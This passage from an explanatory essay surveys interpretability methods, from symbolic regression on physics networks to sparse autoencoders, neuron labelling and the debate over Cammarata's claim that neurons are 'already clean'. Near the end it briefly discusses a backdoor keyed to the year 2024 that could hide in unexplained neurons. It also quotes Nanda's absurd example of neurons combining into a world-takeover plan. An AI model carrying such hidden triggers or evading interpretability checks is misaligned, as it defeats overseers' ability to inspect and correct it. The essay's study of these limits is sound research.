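which is Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. The worst estimates were mostly for bodies with little effect on the others, such as small moons, because a body's path under gravity hardly depends on its own mass. Lemos and colleagues then put the formula in place of the network's force component and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits had drifted away from the true ones within months, but the formula with the new masses did as well as Newton's law with the correct ones.

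Vafa and colleagues' orbit model also predicted the planets well, yet symbolic regression found only a nonsensical force law in it. Their model was a transformer, whose design did not constrain how it represented orbits. The graph network had to compute a quantity for each pair of bodies, make it equal and opposite for the two, add up the results and divide by a mass. Those requirements are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so only the formula for the force was left to find.

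Lemos and colleagues say that their success depended on these assumptions, spherical symmetry, and helpful choices such as using logarithmic distances. The data also contained some of the answer, because NASA's tables list positions computed from a gravitational model fitted to observations. These positions are therefore cleaner than any data Kepler or Newton had. The result shows that the method can recover a law when people have supplied the surrounding theory, but it is weaker evidence that the method could find a law in a field without such a theory.

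### Finding the concept behind a classifier

Force laws predict numbers, so a formula can match the network's values directly. But many scientific networks are classifiers, which might, for example, decide which phase a material is in. Wetzel (2024) points out in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* that such a network can base its decisions on a simple quantity that symbolic regression still fails to find.

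Take a network that decides whether a point lies inside a circle. The readable concept is $g = x^2 + y^2$, the squared distance from the centre. But the network could just as well compute $g^3$, or any other increasing function of $g$, and move its cut-off to match. In general it has the form

$$F(x) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\phi(g(x))\big),$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and $\phi$ is an invertible transformation that may be very complicated. Training gives the network no reason to choose a simple $\phi$, so a formula fitted to its output would have to reproduce all that irrelevant complexity.

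Wetzel's solution is to ignore the output's value and look at which way it increases fastest. This direction is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \phi(g(x)) = \phi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x).$$

The transformation changes the gradient's length but leaves it along the same line. At the point (3, 4), the gradient of $g$ is (6, 8) and that of $g^3$ is (11,250, 15,000). Scaled to length 1, both become (0.6, 0.8). A wrong concept such as $x + y$ gives (0.71, 0.71). Symbolic regression can therefore search for a short formula whose scaled gradients match the network's throughout the data. Wetzel proved that the formula and the network contain the same information if their scaled gradients match everywhere, the functions are smooth, and the data form a region without gaps or holes.

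Real data often violate these conditions, especially images and categorical data. ReLU neurons also cause trouble because their gradients jump, so Wetzel recommends smoother ones and removes the final sigmoid before the search. But someone interpreting an existing network may not have chosen its neurons. The method also finds only the quantity, so a reader who wants the complete rule still has to work out the cut-off.

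Wetzel describes the method as functional rather than mechanistic, since it treats two networks that compute $g$ in completely different ways as the same. A follow-up, *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024), extends the method to any single neuron inside a network. The paper applies it to networks that compare pairs of inputs and recovers quantities the researchers already knew, including ones that stay constant as a physical system moves. If a concept is spread over many neurons, as superposition would predict, there may be no single neuron to examine.

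Readers also need context to understand a formula. Wetzel's example is $\lambda = h/p$, one of the simplest equations in physics, which means little to someone who doesn't know that in quantum mechanics every moving object has a wavelength. Symbolic regression can limit a formula's length and the operations it uses, but Wetzel leaves the reader to supply the context.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

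No one expects to find a short formula for playing chess well. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned the game by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned anything that the best human players didn't know but could be taught.

They represented a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, compares the search for a meaningful new one to looking for a needle in a haystack. The researchers narrowed the search by using AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores several ways the game might continue. For a given position, they compared the line it preferred with lines it judged worse, and looked for a direction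 $v$ that separates them:

$$\text{minimise } \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves along the preferred line and a worse one, respectively. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, favours directions that involve few neurons. This problem is convex, so standard software can solve it reliably.

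Most of these directions wouldn't help a player. To select the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on positions that illustrated a concept and kept the concept if the student then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They counted a concept as new if it was easier to reconstruct from the patterns in activations from AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in activations from human games.

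Both filters run without human judgement, but a person may still be unable to learn a concept that an earlier AlphaZero can. Four top grandmasters were therefore tested as well. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices for them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set.

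This is encouraging, but the study had only four players and no control group. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, familiarity with AlphaZero's style or differences in difficulty between the two sets. The scores measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, which is a reasonable standard given how strong AlphaZero is. Winning more games against other people would be better evidence that the players had learned something about chess.

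The grandmasters learned these concepts from examples, without anyone having to put the concepts into words. The procedure extracted this teaching material automatically, but it did not produce a stated principle. Any verbal account of a concept had to come from a person who studied the positions.

### A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported a medical result from a much larger network, the 7-billion-parameter model Pleiades. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control genes. Prima Mente, the neuroscience company behind the model, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

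Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a search for the signal behind those predictions. The researchers first trained simple classifiers on Pleiades' activations and found that the model represents both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but this did not show which it used to detect the disease. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

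The researchers tested the idea with a much simpler model that did not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They trained the model on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

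| Predictors | AUROC on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The length model probably does better than guessing, but its interval is wide and overlaps heavily with those for methylation and cell type. With 25 people, a few different results could change the models' ranking. The classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it does not simply detect any brain disease.

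Fragment length could be a reliable signal without reflecting Alzheimer's itself. Goodfire acknowledges that it could instead reflect some artefact of how the data were collected. The separate test group helps rule out quirks of the first study, but not a bias that both studies share. Establishing a biological cause would require laboratory work.

Outside confirmation matters here because Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). The January announcement reports no outside replication and describes validation in larger groups as underway. As of June 2026, Goodfire's list of published research contained no follow-up. For now, fragment length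 is a promising hypothesis, which people chose from a very large number of possible signals with the network's help.

### What people contributed

In every case people made choices that shaped the answer, although they made them at different stages.

| Case | Choice of variables | Choice of architecture | Recognition of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles and dark matter (Cranmer and colleagues) | Distances and displacements in place of raw positions | Messages between pairs that add up | People compared the formulas with known forces and physical intuition |
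| Solar system (Lemos and colleagues) | Displacements in spherical coordinates, with logarithmic distances | Two of Newton's laws, and a mass for each body | People recognised Newton's formula |
| Classifiers (Wetzel) | The inputs and the operations a formula may use | Smooth neurons | A reader supplies the context |
| AlphaZero (Schut and colleagues) | Pairs of preferred and worse lines of play | An existing network, with concepts restricted to directions | Grandmasters learned from examples |
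| Alzheimer's (Goodfire) | Regions of the genome and seven measures of length | An existing model, a sparse autoencoder and a simple classifier | Researchers matched the features to fragment length |

The physics methods come closest to being fully automatic. Once researchers had set them up, software could train the network, search for formulas and choose one without help. But in the solar system study, people had already built much of the theory into the network. The Alzheimer's work started from a network with far fewer assumptions about the disease, and people had to inspect its features and decide what to test next. There seems to be a general trade-off in which the less people assume before training, the more they have to interpret afterwards. So far, nobody has automated that interpretation for an unfamiliar scientific problem.

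### Whether the world has to have a short law

Symbolic regression favors short formulas, which helps when the true relationship is simple. The dark-matter formula was less accurate than the network on halos similar to the training data but more accurate on halos that differed from it. Cranmer and colleagues connect this with the physicist Eugene Wigner's observation that simple mathematics describes nature remarkably well. In a field that simple mathematics doesn't describe well, favoring short formulas would discard real structure along with noise. A search limited to short formulas will also return one whether or not a law exists, so finding a formula is not evidence of a law. Lemos and colleagues therefore recommend treating the results as candidates for further experiments.

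Even when a system follows a short law, regression can recover it from a network only if the law appears in a part the software can isolate, in variables that keep the formula short. Every particle simulation followed a short law, and the unrestricted graph networks predicted the motion well, but regression recovered none of the laws from them. In all the clear successes, people knew enough physics to arrange for both conditions.

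Researchers may still be able to extract useful principles where there is no short law. AlphaZero's concepts are not formulas, and fragment length is a statistical clue that may be one of many. Such results are harder to check than a law. Newton's law makes exact predictions about bodies outside the training data, and a single clear failure would count against it. A chess concept allows exceptions and a medical marker gives only probabilities, so confirming either takes many players or patients, more than the four grandmasters and the test group of 25 people.

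## Finding readable parts inside large language models

The physicists who recovered force laws knew which variables to look for, such as distance and mass. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which deals with grammar, geography, computer code and almost everything else people write about. Researchers therefore first have to find parts of the model that a description can refer to.

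A program might find that a model answers "Austin" whenever neurons 310, 4,812 and 9,077 are active together. This finding could be accurate without being understandable. If the three neurons respond to Texas, to capitals and to questions, people can read the finding as a rule, check it and try it on other states. But if each neuron responds to three unrelated things, the same finding has $3^3 = 27$ possible readings, and one about ten such neurons has 59,049. A procedure that starts from unreadable parts can't fix this by writing better rules.

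Researchers have mainly tried to interpret neurons, which are part of the model itself, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break up the model's activations. Interest shifted from neurons to autoencoders around 2023, and some of it has recently shifted back.

### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also introduced a way to score the descriptions without human judges.

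For each neuron, GPT-4 received a few passages in which the neuron was especially active, with the activation marked beside every token (a word or piece of a word). It then wrote a short description, such as "names of Canadian cities". In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. Some of these were passages where the neuron was most active, and others were random. The score was the correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and real activations. The predictions can account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the real activations, so a score of 0.7 means that they can account for about half of it.

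Only 5,203 neurons scored above 0.7, which is the 1.7% that Hindustan Times and others still quote. On random passages alone, the number fell to 732. Descriptions written from a neuron's strongest responses evidently predicted its ordinary behaviour poorly.

A score may be low because the neuron has no single meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because GPT-4 found the right meaning but then guessed the activations badly. People whom OpenAI paid to write descriptions also got low scores, so GPT-4's descriptions were not the only problem. The method did even worse on larger models. None of this proved that the neurons were polysemantic, but the result strengthened the belief that they were, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* recounts.

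### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the trouble is superposition, the remedy is to look for directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons. A tiny example shows why this could work. Suppose a network has to record three properties in only two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When only the second property is present, with strength 2, the two numbers are $(-1,\ 1.73)$. Taking the dot product of this pair with each direction and replacing negative results with zero gives 0, 2 and 0, which recovers the property exactly. The first number changes with all three properties, so someone who looked only at that number might call it polysemantic.

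This method depends on the properties rarely occurring together. If the second and third are both present with strength 2, the numbers are $(-2,\ 0)$ and the same calculation gives 0, 1 and 1, which is half the true strength for the second and third. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and both numbers are zero.

For a real model nobody knows the directions, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. It takes the model's activations $x$, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and turns them into a much longer list of feature activations $f$. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

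$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and the constants $b$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from few of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers fix the length of the columns because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the columns huge. Many later versions replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features.

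The method is attractive for automatic extraction because no person has to say what the features should be. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features in one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), one of them corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. The feature therefore affected the model's behaviour as well as correlating with a topic. Anthropic cautioned that mapping such features did not explain all of the model's computation or, by itself, make the model safer.

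### Where the features come apart

The loss function rewards short lists of features that reconstruct the activations. It does not require these to be the features the model uses, and this causes most of the method's known faults.

The sparsity penalty can make a feature miss some examples of its concept. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" and "is the word snake" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. For the word "snake", using both features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore lowers the penalty by absorbing the "starts with s" direction into its "snake" feature, and the "starts with s" feature no longer activates on "snake". Chanin and colleagues found such absorption in trained autoencoders. A rule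 built on the "starts with s" feature would work for most words but fail on exceptions that no one could guess from the feature's name.

Features also split as the dictionary grows. In a small model, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one feature for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it became three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. All three may reflect real distinctions, but the number of concepts a model seems to have depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked.

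Training the autoencoder twice can produce different features even at the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting point, and found that about 30% of the features appeared in every run. An extraction procedure would need a reason to report one run's features rather than another's.

The reconstruction also leaves out part of the original activations. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. At least some of what GPT-4 gained from the other nine tenths was therefore in the part left out, which has no labels.

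Readable features are also weaker evidence of what a model has learned than they seem. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, can produce features that score well on common measures. This can happen because language has regularities that survive a pass through a random network, and an autoencoder can pick them up. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect what the model learned, but a score averaged over a whole dictionary of features often doesn't distinguish a trained model from a random one.

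Even a perfect list of features may leave out how they fit together. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* gives the example of networks that place the days of the week around a circle. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a full turn moves each day to the next. A list of seven separate features, one for each day, would be accurate but would omit the circular arrangement that makes "the day after" a single operation.

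### Why DeepMind reduced its work on autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and released large collections of them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team announced that they were giving this research lower priority because the features the autoencoders found had not helped enough with a practical task.

One study compared classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A simple linear classifier that used the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were missing from its training data. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse on these unfamiliar requests, though training new autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear classifier also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, which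 suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples of harmful requests, which an extraction procedure would lack. If people already know the concept, learning it directly from examples is likely to work better than looking for it in a dictionary that an autoencoder learned without being trained to find it. The DeepMind team still saw some use for autoencoders in exploring for concepts that nobody has labelled, which is what an extraction procedure has to do. Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's fits that view, because the researchers used features to form a hypothesis about fragment length and then tested it by other means. DeepMind's result is more damaging to the hope that a dictionary could list everything a model represents.

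### A fairer test for neurons

Much of the case for autoencoders rested on the assumption that neurons were worse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and concluded that earlier studies had compared autoencoders with the wrong numbers.

In a transformer, each layer of neurons mixes its activations into a shorter list of outputs. Earlier comparisons used the entries of this list as the alternative to autoencoder features. But the outputs have no natural axes, because the network could rotate them and later weights could undo the rotation, just as the adder could store mixtures of its two numbers. Each neuron, however, passes separately through a non-linear function, so there is some reason to expect training to line up features with individual neurons.

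The test was subject–verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers ranked the neurons by their contribution to this preference on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set the others to their average activations. They measured the circuit's faithfulness on held-out sentences, which is calculated like loss recovered but with the strength of the preference, $m$, in place of the loss. A circuit scores 100% if its preference for the right verb is as strong as the whole model's, and 0% if it is no stronger than that of a model with every neuron set to its average. The researchers also checked that averaging only the circuit's neurons destroyed the preference.

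Using neurons instead of outputs made the necessary circuits about a hundred times smaller. That nearly caught up with the autoencoders, and a better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. The usual ranking estimates a neuron's contribution by changing its activation in ten small steps and averaging the effects, which can be noisy. Arora and colleagues held certain non-linear parts of the model fixed for each input, so that a neuron's contribution became a single product,

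$$\text{contribution} = \Delta v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the singular and the plural sentence. If the activation rises by 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the preference, the neuron contributes 0.6. This needs one pass through the model instead of ten.

With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results in both tests, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it acts. The model has 458,752 neurons. Neurons also gave good results when the researchers supplied only the original sentences, without contrasting versions. This matters for automation because writing a contrasting version requires someone to guess in advance what the model is responding to.

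Subject–verb agreement in sentences built from templates is a narrow test, although additional results from two Gemma models are consistent with it. The autoencoders came from one published collection, with dictionaries eight times the size of the model's activations, and better ones might outperform neurons. The experiment does show that researchers had dismissed neurons without a fair comparison. Because neurons are the model's own parts, using them also introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training.

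A second experiment tested whether the neurons were readable. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the software selected 257 neurons with large contributions. Another model had already described each neuron, making 20 attempts and keeping the best one according to a simulation test much like the one from 2023. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's researchers had found the same kinds of steps in a different model, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder.

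Changing a group's activations usually had the expected effect. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. Only changes to the "state" group left the model's first choice the same. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

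### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, made a much broader claim for neurons in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. It is 26,000 words long, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

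The best-known example of that evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it in 2020, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description: it responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. These have no obvious connection, so the neuron became the standard example of a network representing unrelated concepts in one neuron.

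Cammarata looked at the same images again for one thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes suppress it. He reports more than a hundred neurons in this network that detect a pose or shape across different kinds of object.

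The V-shape explanation improves on "cats and cars" because it covers images that the old description would have got wrong, such as the pool table. But it may be incomplete. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. If a cat's face excites the neuron more than an equally sharp V drawn on paper, the shape alone doesn't fully describe what the neuron detects. The explanation also has to account for the cat legs.

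Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi, including several of its examples. In one, a language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it arbitrary.

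Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to Base64 strings and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings he found words with "pr", and a translation of the Bengali also led back to "pr".

Superposition would put unrelated things in the same neuron, while recursive generalization groups things that are related, at least in how the network processes them. Related meanings can share one description, and an extraction program could look for the link between them. If the meanings were unrelated, the program would need a description for each and would have to work out which applied every time the neuron fired. Cammarata thinks superposition is rare enough to ignore in practice, and attributes the remaining confusion to poor tools, poor descriptions and flaws in older networks.

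### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% had no explanation yet. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

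A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron can activate strongly in either direction, and the two directions can mean different things, so Arora and colleagues also label them separately.

| Model | Unit | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | Guesses from the description correlate with the real activations above 0.7 | 1.7% |
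| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The first and last rows use different models, units and standards. Mowshowitz, who admires the essay, warns against treating the figures as a like-for-like improvement. Counting poles is generous because a neuron with two unrelated meanings, one at each pole, counts as two successes. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

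The standard probably matters more. Suppose a neuron has one obvious function, and a description of it accounts for 40% of the variation in the neuron's activations, while the rest comes from weak responses to many kinds of text. The best possible correlation between predicted and actual activations is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, so the neuron fails the 2023 test, though it could easily pass the 2026 one.

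The two results for GPT-2 XL make the best comparison because they concern the same network. Chance explains little of the difference, since a random sample of 500 estimates a share of 70% to within about 4 percentage points. The rise must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Someone could find out by scoring the new descriptions with the old simulation test. If most passed, the neurons were readable all along, but if most failed, the 70% would mainly reflect a different standard for understanding a neuron.

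### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The three triggers of the "do it yourself" neuron are linked by a history, but a person who knows that it responds to "iy" can't predict that it will respond to "do it yourself". By the prediction test, the neuron therefore has two meanings, or one meaning with an exception to memorise. Cammarata would count it as one neuron with grouped meanings. Both descriptions fit the facts, but Nanda's will make the extracted rule longer, which is a drawback because extraction is supposed to reduce length.

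A flexible vocabulary makes the problem worse. One of the essay's examples is a neuron for the righteousness someone feels when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. The neuron may be that specific, but a labeller who can use descriptions this elaborate could find a common thread in many random collections of text. Cammarata says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't found the right explanation yet. He may be right, but if every failure to find an explanation is treated as a reason to keep looking, no neuron could be evidence against the theory.

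Controls could settle much of this. Researchers could mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and see how often a labeller who doesn't know they were mixed reports one main meaning. They could also run the same audit on a network with random weights. If the artificial and untrained neurons also came out 70% or 90% clean, the original figures would be weak evidence about language models. If they came out near zero, Cammarata's case would be much stronger. Either way, researchers should test whether the descriptions predict activations on text the labeller hasn't seen.

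Other researchers objected to the conclusions people drew from the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and argued that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because someone could identify 90% of a model's parts and still have almost no idea how the model works.

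One commentator observed that the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including some at OpenAI, merely thought the essay was fine. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, suggested that the day it came out might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, though Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them.

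The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some of the people who gave the praise were therefore not disinterested, though they may still have been sincere.

Cammarata is more cautious in the essay than some of its admirers are. He presents it as a working hypothesis and calls the language-model audit preliminary. His most hopeful prediction is that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this highly speculative. He has promised a technical paper with the language-model experiments, and outside researchers will need it to check the 90% figure. For now, the reinterpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is the best-supported part, because anyone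 can look at the images. It removes a famous argument for superposition but doesn't show that superposition is rare in language models.

Neurons also make up only part of a transformer. Attention heads work differently, and the running total passed from layer to layer contains no neurons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will be enough. He considers the layers of neurons fairly tractable already and expects to need other methods for the rest of the model.

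### What a name leaves out

Even if the audit is right, correct labels can still miss the behaviour that matters. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If the audit's rates hold for the whole model, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles have no explanation. A backdoor like the one that responded to the year 2024 might use only a handful of them. It might instead use a minor function of a neuron whose main function is harmless, and a label that describes only the main function would miss it.

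The labels from the Dallas question show that a neuron's description can be far from its role. One of the neurons that help the model say "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Another, in the group for Dallas, is described as responding mainly to Houston. Both descriptions may accurately summarize what usually activates the neurons, but a reader couldn't guess from them what the neurons do here. The researchers worked that out from the neurons' place in the circuit and from experiments.

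Nanda's deeper objection concerns combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times reports his deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. With 1.6 million neurons there are about 1.3 trillion possible pairs, and the Dallas question alone involved 257 neurons. Labels for single neurons describe these combinations only if the neurons' effects simply add up, which they often don't because each layer applies non-linear functions.

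Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question, but he argues that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, where each solved clue limits the others. Once researchers know what feeds into a neuron and what reads from it, a wrong description should stand out. On this view, understanding a whole network could be easier than finding one fuzzy concept such as "deception" among many unlabelled neurons. The comparison also weakens his argument, because a wrong word can make the wrong words around it look right. Crossword solvers usually notice when they reach a clue that nothing fits, but researchers may get no such warning, because a loose enough description fits almost any neuron.

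Arora and colleagues similarly note that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, even when every neuron has a description. For the Dallas question, software found the 257 neurons and labeled them, but people set aside 12 neurons from all the circuits by hand, chose the 23 that seemed most meaningful and decided which belonged together.

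## Turning the parts into rules that can replace the network

Correctly naming every part of a network doesn't determine what the network computes. In the adder, the new carry depends on three binary digits: the old carry and the two incoming digits. Three digits have eight possible combinations, and the new carry could be 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The same names fit all 256 rules, only one of which adds correctly.

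To single out that rule, a description has to state which parts affect which, by how much and under what conditions. If it is precise enough for a computer to run, researchers can replace the matching piece of the network with it and measure what changes. A label such as "words about Texas" can't be tested this way because it doesn't give a number for any input. A description can also pass the test without being understandable. Huang and colleagues' program of 16 million lines matched its transformer exactly, but nobody could read it.

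Researchers have tried to get such descriptions from language models by writing code that imitates attention heads, by tracing single answers through a substitute model, by training models with very few connections, and by splitting a model's weights into simpler pieces.

### Writing programs for attention heads

For each token in a text, an attention head computes weights that add up to 1 and collects information from other positions in those proportions. For a text of $n$ tokens, these weights form an $n \times n$ table called the head's attention pattern. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for Python programs that compute this table from the text alone.

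The study covered all 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT-base and GPT-2 small, with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. Unlike the other three, BERT, an older Google model, lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

The software ran each model on simple children's stories and recorded the patterns. It kept the strongest 2.5% of the weights, wrote them out as text and put them into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a Python function that was supposed to reproduce the head's pattern on new sentences. The function could call standard language software, for example to find the subject of a verb. The software ran the function and showed Claude the sentences on which the function had done best and worst, and Claude could revise it once. The whole library cost about $150, or nine cents a head.

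To measure how well a program's table $\hat A$ matches the real table $A$, the researchers divided the overlap of the two by their combined extent:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}.$$

The second head in GPT-2's first layer makes a simple example. In a sentence about a girl called Lily who "said with a smile", nearly every token attends to itself, with a weight of 0.993 for "smile", 0.975 for "said" and 0.968 for the full stop. The function has to split the sentence into tokens and return a table whose rows add up to 1, with zeros wherever a token would attend to a later one. For this head, the core of such a function can be a single rule:

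$$\hat A_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } i = j, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

In the row for the full stop, the overlap is 0.968 and the larger values add up to 1.032, so the similarity is 0.968 / 1.032, or about 0.94. The full stop gives 2% of its attention to an earlier quotation mark, which the rule misses. That 2% could be noise or a trace of a second function, and we can't tell which from the similarity score.

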